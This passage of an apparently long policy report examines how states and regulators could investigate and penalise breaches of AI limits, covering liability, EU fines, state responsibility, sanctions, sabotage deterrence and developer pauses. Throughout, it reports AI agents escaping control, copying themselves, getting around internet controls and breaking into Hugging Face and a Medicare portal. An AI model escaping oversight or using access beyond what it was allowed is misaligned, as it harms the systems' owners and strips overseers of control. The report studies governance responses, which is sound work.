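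Aviation's rule that the state where a plane crashes leads the investigation would work poorly here. The wreckage and recorders from a crash are usually in that state. Under the same rule A would lead, because the copies ran there, but most of the records are in B. A joint team with a leader from neither state would be more practical. It could publish its findings in stages, since it might confirm within days that the copies came from the developer's model but need months to decide whether anyone had been careless.

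### Do the nuclear and chemical models fit?

Critics of comparisons between AI investigations and weapons inspections point out that weapons inspectors look for physical evidence. Plutonium's composition reveals its history, and traces of sarin stayed in the soil at Ghouta long enough for a laboratory to find them. An AI developer, however, can edit a log file without leaving any sign of the change, so an inspection that finds nothing would be weak evidence of innocence.

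However, digital evidence often exists in more than one place. When an agent crosses a network, the hosting company, the victim and the firms that carry the traffic may each have a record that the developer cannot delete. Developers could also write logs to storage that allows additions but no changes. A gap would then be suspicious in itself, much as North Korea's refusal was, and a treaty could make failure to keep the records a violation. This reply is convincing for an agent that breaks into other people's systems, but not for forbidden research inside a single company, which may leave no records anywhere else.

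A second criticism is that weapons treaties mostly deal with governments, while private companies develop most frontier AI and rely on secrets to compete. The chemical treaty, however, covers commercial plants, which OPCW inspectors visit regularly, and the chemical industry helped negotiate the rules that protect its secrets. But a chemical company risks losing a recipe that is often already patented, whereas someone who copied an AI developer's weights would have the whole product.

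The record of these earlier arrangements is perhaps a stronger reason for doubt. The strongest inspection right has never been used, North Korea kept the IAEA out, and vetoes in the Security Council stopped inquiries. Inspection rights seem to work worst against powerful states and their allies, and the most capable AI developers are in the United States and China. Supporters can answer that investigators learned a great deal in North Korea and Syria despite obstruction. They can also point out that many AI incidents, like those at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, would be accidents that no government ordered, and that the government concerned might want to know the cause as much as anyone.

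The aviation model fits such cases much better than the weapons treaties do. States could agree to joint inquiries into causes without first agreeing on limits or accusing anyone. But a government that had ordered the copying might call it an accident to get the gentler procedure. A treaty could guard against this by letting safety investigators hand over the case if they find signs of a deliberate order. Staff would then have less reason to speak freely, a problem that aviation has never fully resolved either.

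## Responsibility and penalties after a proven breach

If an inquiry confirms that a developer's AI agent broke a treaty limit, the developer would answer to a regulator or court under national law. Its government might also be responsible to other states, either because the agent's act counts as the state's own or because the government did too little to prevent it. The developer can therefore face a large fine even if its government is not responsible.

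### Who is liable under national law

The law treats an AI agent as a tool, so a court can punish only a person or company behind it. Criminal law is hard to apply when nobody gave an order. The main American hacking statute, for example, applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal. A victim can sue for negligence, but has to show both carelessness and a loss. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, find significant gaps in American liability and consumer law, and note that a victim might struggle even to establish a right to sue. They want legislators to penalise violations of development and release standards directly, so that a case would not depend on a measurable loss.

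Companies can also share responsibility for a breach. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration error at Irregular, an outside testing firm, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. A law could hold the developer liable to the victims and let it recover the damages from its contractor. Victims would then not have to work out which company made the mistake, and developers would have a reason to check their contractors' work.

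### Fines

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds information or ignores its other requests.

The €15 million figure is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover below €500 million. That is a heavy penalty for a small firm but trivial for a state laboratory with no sales, since it is the price of only about 500 H100 chips. Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If a company's sales double in a year, the maximum fine is only 1.5% of its current turnover.

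By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any developer over the escaped agents. KultureGeek reports that the Commission received answers to its questions from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The sources also suggested getting around the AI Act's research exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support because it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. OpenAI could still object that its agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission's powers took effect.

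A fine deters a company only if its expected cost (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is larger than the expected gain from breaking the rule. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest possible fine is $1.2 billion. At a 25% chance of being caught, the expected cost is $0.3 billion. If breaking the rule brought in an extra $0.5 billion, for instance by getting a model to market sooner, the developer would still gain $0.2 billion on average. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 42% for the fine to deter the developer. If the gain were more than $1.2 billion, the fine would be too small even if the developer were certain to be caught.

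### Suspending a model or its training

For any company, 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. Suspending its products for longer than that can cost more than the maximum fine, as these figures for the same $40 billion company show:

| Penalty | Cost if caught | Expected cost at a 25% chance | Chance of being caught that cancels a $0.5 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion | 42% |
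| Half of all sales stopped for 30 days | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion | 30% |
| Half of all sales stopped for 90 days | $4.9 billion | $1.2 billion | 10% |
| All sales stopped for 90 days | $9.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 5% |

The table counts lost sales, which overstates the damage because the company would save on electricity and other costs while its models were off. It could also understate the damage if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. The shutdown would hurt customers too, and a government might hesitate to switch off a model that its own hospitals and ministries used.

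A regulator can suspend sales only in its own territory. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but it calculates fines on worldwide turnover. If a company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, the Commission would have to ban all the company's models there for 55 days before the lost sales equalled the maximum fine.

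Suspending training or internal use would stop the dangerous work itself, whereas suspending sales would not affect a model that the developer used only internally, for example to automate its research. Normally only the developer's own government could order such a suspension, and it would be reluctant to give foreign rivals time to catch up. A treaty could reduce that worry by setting a minimum suspension for each kind of serious breach, which would apply to American and Chinese developers alike. Each government would still have to trust the other to impose it.

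### Licences and personal liability

A developer can lose a licence only where the law requires one. Trager and colleagues propose requiring licences for frontier models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Their scheme would allow training runs of that size under supervision, whereas the draft superintelligence treaty would ban them. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, so a developer that lost its licence would also lose access to other companies' chips.

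Permanently revoking a large developer's licence would be so disruptive that the developer might doubt any government would do it. A regulator could more credibly threaten smaller penalties, such as withdrawing permission for the next training run or for tests that give agents network access.

The AI Act's rule for model developers fines companies, which can treat the fines as a cost of doing business. Executives would probably take more care if they might go to prison. But a law that punished only those who knew about a danger could punish the wrong people. At OpenAI, some staff had seen warning signs, while the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped their significance. Such a law would expose the staff who read the alerts to punishment and give executives a reason to avoid asking about dangers.

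Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports personally, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can face ten years in prison. A similar law could require AI developers' executives to certify that agents under test cannot reach the internet and that someone has reviewed every alert. Prosecutors would then need to prove only that an executive knew the certificate was false. The threat of prosecution could still make employees less open with investigators, so the law would work best if it covered false statements but not honest mistakes.

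### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the main statement of when a state is responsible for a breach, the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under the articles, a state is responsible when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them widely.

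The acts of a state's bodies, such as its army or a government laboratory, count as the state's own acts even if officials exceed their orders. A private company's acts normally do not, unless the company was "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the Court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it because there was not enough evidence that the United States had directed the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a government that paid a company to build hacking agents would not automatically be responsible for every attack the agents made.

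A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm by others. Lawyers call this duty of care due diligence, and discussions of it usually start with two old cases.

In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to pay for damage done by a company it did not own. The tribunal also regulated the smelter by limiting its emissions and requiring it to keep measurements.

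In the Corfu Channel case, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines. But it found in 1949 that Albania must have known about them, because it watched the coast closely, and should have warned the ships. The Court accepted indirect evidence because Albania controlled the territory where direct evidence would be. Investigators in an AI case would also need to be allowed to use indirect evidence, because the developer and its government hold most of the logs.

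Neither case involved computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. The United States or China could deny that it had any binding duty to restrain its companies' AI agents, so a treaty would have to create that duty explicitly.

### An agent that nobody told to act

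The Medicare intrusion shows how hard it would be to hold a state responsible under these rules. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no evidence that any American official directed its agent, so the intrusion was not an act of the United States. Australia also could not easily show that the US government had failed to take due care, since OpenAI itself apparently did not know about the intrusion for 54 days. The known harm was minor, whereas the Trail Smelter tribunal required serious injury. The United States would therefore probably owe Australia nothing. A second intrusion might be different, because OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents with its agents, and the US government would find it hard to claim that it had no warning.

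Small changes to the facts would change the answer:

| What happened | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|
| A private developer's agent attacked without instructions, and the government had no warning | Probably not |
| The government knew that the developer's agents kept escaping and did nothing | Possibly, for its own failure to prevent the attack |
| The government paid for the agent but did not direct the attack | Probably not for the attack itself |
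| The government told the developer to carry out the attack | Yes |
| An agent escaped from a government laboratory without orders | Probably, if the escape broke an obligation |
| The government learned of the attack and then endorsed and continued it | Yes, once it had adopted the attack as its own |

The government laboratory is the least certain case, because the articles cover officials who exceed their orders and an agent is not an official. The state might argue that no person acted. A better view is that the laboratory acted when it started the agent and connected it to a network, much as an army acts when it lays a mine that explodes later. A state could therefore be responsible for an agent's escape from its own laboratory but not for the same escape from a private company. This would give a government that wanted to avoid responsibility a reason to leave risky work to companies.

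A treaty could close this gap by making states answer for private developers too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space, and a 1972 convention requires the launching state to pay for damage on the ground even if it took every precaution. After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

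Under such a rule, Australia would not have to prove that anyone ordered the intrusion or was careless. But states accepted liability for damage caused by space objects when there were few launches and governments carried out most of them. The United States and China run far more AI agents than all the satellites they have launched, and they would have the most to lose from accepting the rule.

### Courts, the Security Council and sanctions

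International law has no equivalent of a fine for states. A state responsible for a breach has to stop it and repair the damage, usually by paying compensation. An international court can order this only if the state has accepted its jurisdiction. Even then the state may refuse to pay, as Albania did for more than 40 years after the International Court of Justice awarded compensation to Britain. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either. Other countries could therefore sue them there for breaching an AI treaty only if the treaty provided for it.

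An injured state can also take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the state that broke the rules, such as a trade concession. The injured state must first ask the other to comply, keep the response proportionate, use no force and stop once the violation ends. The International Law Commission left open whether states that have not been injured may do the same. This is a serious gap for limits on AI, because a company that secretly automates its research injures no particular state. The treaty would have to give every member the right to respond.

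The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all states. Trager and colleagues consider referral to the Council highly politicised and favour a faster response for AI. The veto is a larger obstacle, because a Council member involved in a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully but can still vote on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore veto any penalty against themselves, and would probably protect close allies too. The Council can put real pressure on other countries, though North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons despite being under UN sanctions since 2006.

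Governments can also impose sanctions without the Council. This could work against a small country that hosted an illegal data centre. The United States and China are much harder to punish, because most international banks need access to dollars and most countries depend on Chinese goods. Europe already faces this problem with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reports that formal EU proceedings against the two companies could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

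Cutting off the supply of AI chips would do more direct damage to a country's AI industry. Doing this to China would require cooperation from the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, the home countries of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 for its own reasons, so the threat of a cutoff would deter China only if complying would get it more chips than it gets now. Doing it to the United States would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to cut off a country they both depend on for their security, which is hard to imagine.

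A ban on chip sales could slow a state that was planning larger training runs. But chips already installed would keep working, and the ban would do nothing about agents already copying themselves.

### Trade tied to certification

Trager and colleagues propose trade penalties that would not need a Security Council vote. An International AI Organization would certify countries that have adequate rules for civilian AI and enforce them. Member states would ban imports of products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Certifying countries rather than companies would leave inspections of individual developers mostly to national regulators and keep trade secrets away from foreign officials.

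The model comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The United States can bar the airlines of countries that do not meet international safety standards. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a plane that took off there crashed in Sinai. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak rules. The share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that economic pressure can change national laws, although Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

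In a stronger version, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Usually a government that wants to punish a violation has to persuade its legislature to accept the cost, and it may prefer to leave the punishment to other countries. Under this version the restrictions would apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

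The import ban would be hard to apply to software. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a washing machine, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. World trade rules allow restrictions that protect safety or national security, but a country challenging the ban could argue that a less restrictive measure would work as well. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, so a state could move prohibited work into an army laboratory without losing its certificate.

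Certification would probably work well against a medium-sized country that needed foreign chips and customers. It would work poorly against the United States or China, because excluding either would cut the other members off from one of the world's largest markets and some of the best AI models. Trager and colleagues warn that the stronger version could unravel if a few key markets, or possibly just one, left. Both countries would have to value the system enough to stay in it even when it ruled against them.

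### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence aimed at these two countries. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through superintelligence, so each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The measures could escalate from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. They consider treaties ineffective without force behind them, and want states to agree on inspections and explain in advance what would provoke them, so that nobody has to carry out the threat.

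MAIM aims to stop a project before it succeeds, so it does not require a proven breach. However, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in TIME, urges the United States to make clear that dangerous rival projects "will provoke retaliation". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that MAIM relies on pre-emption and does not depend on retaliation. A rival deciding whether to stop would need to know which of these applies, because it has less reason to stop if it expects punishment anyway.

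Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that inspections and clear warnings would reduce it. That is a fair defence of inspections and warnings, but governments that have openly accepted sabotage as policy may also be quicker to act on bad information.

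Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat of attack may not deter a state, because it loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed. If the state thought it had even a 20% chance of finishing before an attack, it would do better to continue, unless it would lose more than the project in the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push the state towards safer methods and force it to spend money protecting its data centres. That is a weaker case for MAIM, which would then slow a determined rival without stopping it.

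A third dispute is about what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose as the trigger fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems build the next generation. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft superintelligence treaty, objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years, and that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. But automation is arriving gradually, as Anthropic's estimates of Claude's share of its research suggest, and Beijing would have no obvious level of automation at which to act.

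Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a roughly 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it would hold back the United States. This is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would in that case delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China would carry out the sabotage and the United States would refuse to back down, which could lead to war. These are one analyst's judgements, and if each of the three were ten percentage points lower, the 25% would fall to 15%.

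Much of this sabotage would also be illegal. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and countermeasures may not involve force. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war and that attitudes will change as governments understand the danger. Courts have so far been stricter. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court also ruled against Britain for sweeping the mines without Albania's permission, although Britain was the victim and wanted the mines as evidence.

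MAIM would be no use against most of the breaches seen in 2026, since no government would bomb a data centre over an agent reading health statistics. It could also make such breaches more likely. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security at AI developers, so that rivals can see what the developers are doing and sabotage it if necessary. But weaker security could also help a thief steal a model's weights, or an agent copy them to a server outside the company.

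## What governments and developers have agreed to and refused

Governments must consent to any limit backed by inspections and penalties, and by early December 2026 the two most important governments had agreed only to discuss AI risks and warn each other about incidents. Developers have promised more, including outside evaluators and slower training, but no public authority can enforce most of these promises.

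### Requests and refusals at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei wanted states to ban the development of biological weapons with AI and to test models by shared standards. He also asked for better evaluation and verification, and for a way to report serious safety incidents internationally, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Altman was less specific, saying he wanted governments accountable to the public to shape the most important decisions, instead of leaving them to "labs in San Francisco alone". Bengio warned that no Council member could contain the threat alone, Arab News reports.

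None of these requests would limit AI autonomy. Amodei's ban would restrict what people use AI for, so an agent that copied itself to a rented server would not violate it. His reporting system is more relevant, because other governments would learn about escaped agents even if no rule forbade the escape.

The United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the session, wanted an international framework to regulate AI, and his British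 counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies.

The American veto in the Council makes China's position hard to interpret, since a government risks little by supporting rules it expects another government to block.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has 40 members who assess existing research on the technology's risks and benefits. They publish an annual report that can inform policy but may not prescribe it. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies and researchers discuss cooperation, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. Neither body covers military AI or has the power to set limits or investigate breaches. The panel could still help a future treaty by giving rival governments a common account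 of what AI systems can do.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after the Security Council session, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended a summit in Washington with an agreement on AI. The two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

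The two governments published similar texts, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference hardly matters for a hotline but could matter in a treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state whose agent had only stolen passwords could argue that a rule on "super intelligence" did not apply.

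Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American government has not disclosed who would be responsible for the channel or how quickly they would have to respond, according to La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026).

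Two experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent did to a Chinese ministry what OpenAI's agent did to the Medicare portal, the US government would have to call China under Triolo's threshold but could choose not to under Chan's. A low threshold could lead to too many calls. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents, and officials who get a call every few days may stop treating the calls as urgent.

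Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. Staffing was a problem at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed.

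The texts also don't require a country that issues an alert to share logs, or a country that receives one to refrain from retaliating. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how either government would assure the other that an escaped agent was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the claim would be weak evidence without supporting records.

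Governments can use a hotline to share only what they know. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI apparently did not know about the Medicare intrusion for 54 days, so governments would not have warned each other through any channel during that time.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, amid new friction over US restrictions on AI chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nine days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had outlined plans to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks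 to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

After the trip, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, VOA reports. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

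Taken literally, the understanding would prohibit the automatic guns on both countries' warships, which can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. Bessent also gave a narrower version, that AI should not independently authorise major military operations, but this requires a definition of "major". Xi and President Biden had reached a clearer understanding in Lima in 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither understanding covers agents that copy themselves or AI systems that build their successors.

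Experts in both countries expect little more for now. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. One of the Chinese experts whose views aisafetychina collected also considered a sweeping framework unrealistic. She recommended narrower work on shared risks, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a common terminology.

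### The G20 and the red-lines deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. On 2 September, G20 ministers had instead unanimously endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles. The principles favour existing rules for each sector over new ones and advise against new regulators for AI, according to Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Before the ministers met in North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

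China endorsed these principles three weeks before its ambassador called for stronger regulation at the Security Council. It could do both because the principles are not binding and recommend existing rules only "where appropriate", as quoted in MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence that the members agree.

G20 leaders will meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December and consider the principles for formal adoption. They are unlikely to adopt a red line there. Their foreign ministers could not agree on a joint text in October, so the United States issued its own statement, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*.

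Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
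- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails could become specific duties fairly easily. The first resembles the termination principle in the Global Call, but does not yet require anyone to stop building a system that fails the test. Britain's AISI planned to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A compact that required such proof before release would therefore face the same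 difficulty as the campaign's proposed ban.

Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact in November 2027, more than ten months after the campaign's deadline. For that to happen, either the American government would have to change its position or the other members would have to proceed without the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Washington's preferred alternative, national expertise, is modestly funded. The American counterpart to AISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

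### Amodei's three steps

Developers began calling for limits on their own work in September. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI systems were starting to help build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents could do. He thought that within six to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

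The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
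3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly treats neither response as an endorsement of the whole plan. Permanent evaluators could fix several weaknesses of the six-day inquiry at OpenAI. They would be present before an incident, when logs still exist, and would not rely on the company to choose which transcripts they saw. Their independence would depend on who paid them and whether they could publish without the company's approval.

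The second step needs government help, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The third step is the hardest. Amodei acknowledged that it is difficult to verify whether authoritarian states keep their commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. These restrictions may protect the American lead, but they give China less reason to accept a common limit, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.

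Employees of AI companies took up the same cause in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a red line. As *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) describes it, developers would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman endorsed the idea. One advantage over a permanent ban is that developers would know what they had to achieve to lift the limit. But they would also have a strong incentive to declare the milestone reached, so someone else would have to judge it.

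### How much the pauses slowed anyone down

OpenAI has paused work mainly in response to incidents. In August it announced that the Hugging Face attack had led it to stop part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet controls, it said it would pause training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It said no incident had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the delay is substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities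 to safety, security and related work, and planned to move more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

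Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But in its stock market listing documents, the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month, which is fairly good evidence that a delay took place because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic is still the only source for the exact length, and it decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to resume.

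Anthropic also adopted a rule on automated AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for work aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished training a frontier model every 48 days, the 14-day rule would leave 34 days to use each one for capability research before the next was ready. Under a 60-day rule, the next model would be ready before the wait ended, so capability researchers would always be using an older model. Both rules depend on what counts as safety research, which Anthropic alone decides under its voluntary rule.

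*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation that go well beyond these voluntary steps. They include risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This power would cover models used only internally, which a ban on release would not. Congress has not passed such a law, and it would apply only in the United States.

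Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's approach reduces the danger. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence also pushes others to race, which is not worthwhile if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate.

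### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on how the companies would oversee their models. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

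The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. These details come from a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

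The accord sets dates, which make it easier to check than a general promise of caution. A company that missed a date would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The Federal Trade Commission might also pursue a developer that falsely advertised its compliance, but not one that left the accord. No Chinese company signed, so the accord gives an American developer no assurance that its foreign rivals are showing the same restraint.

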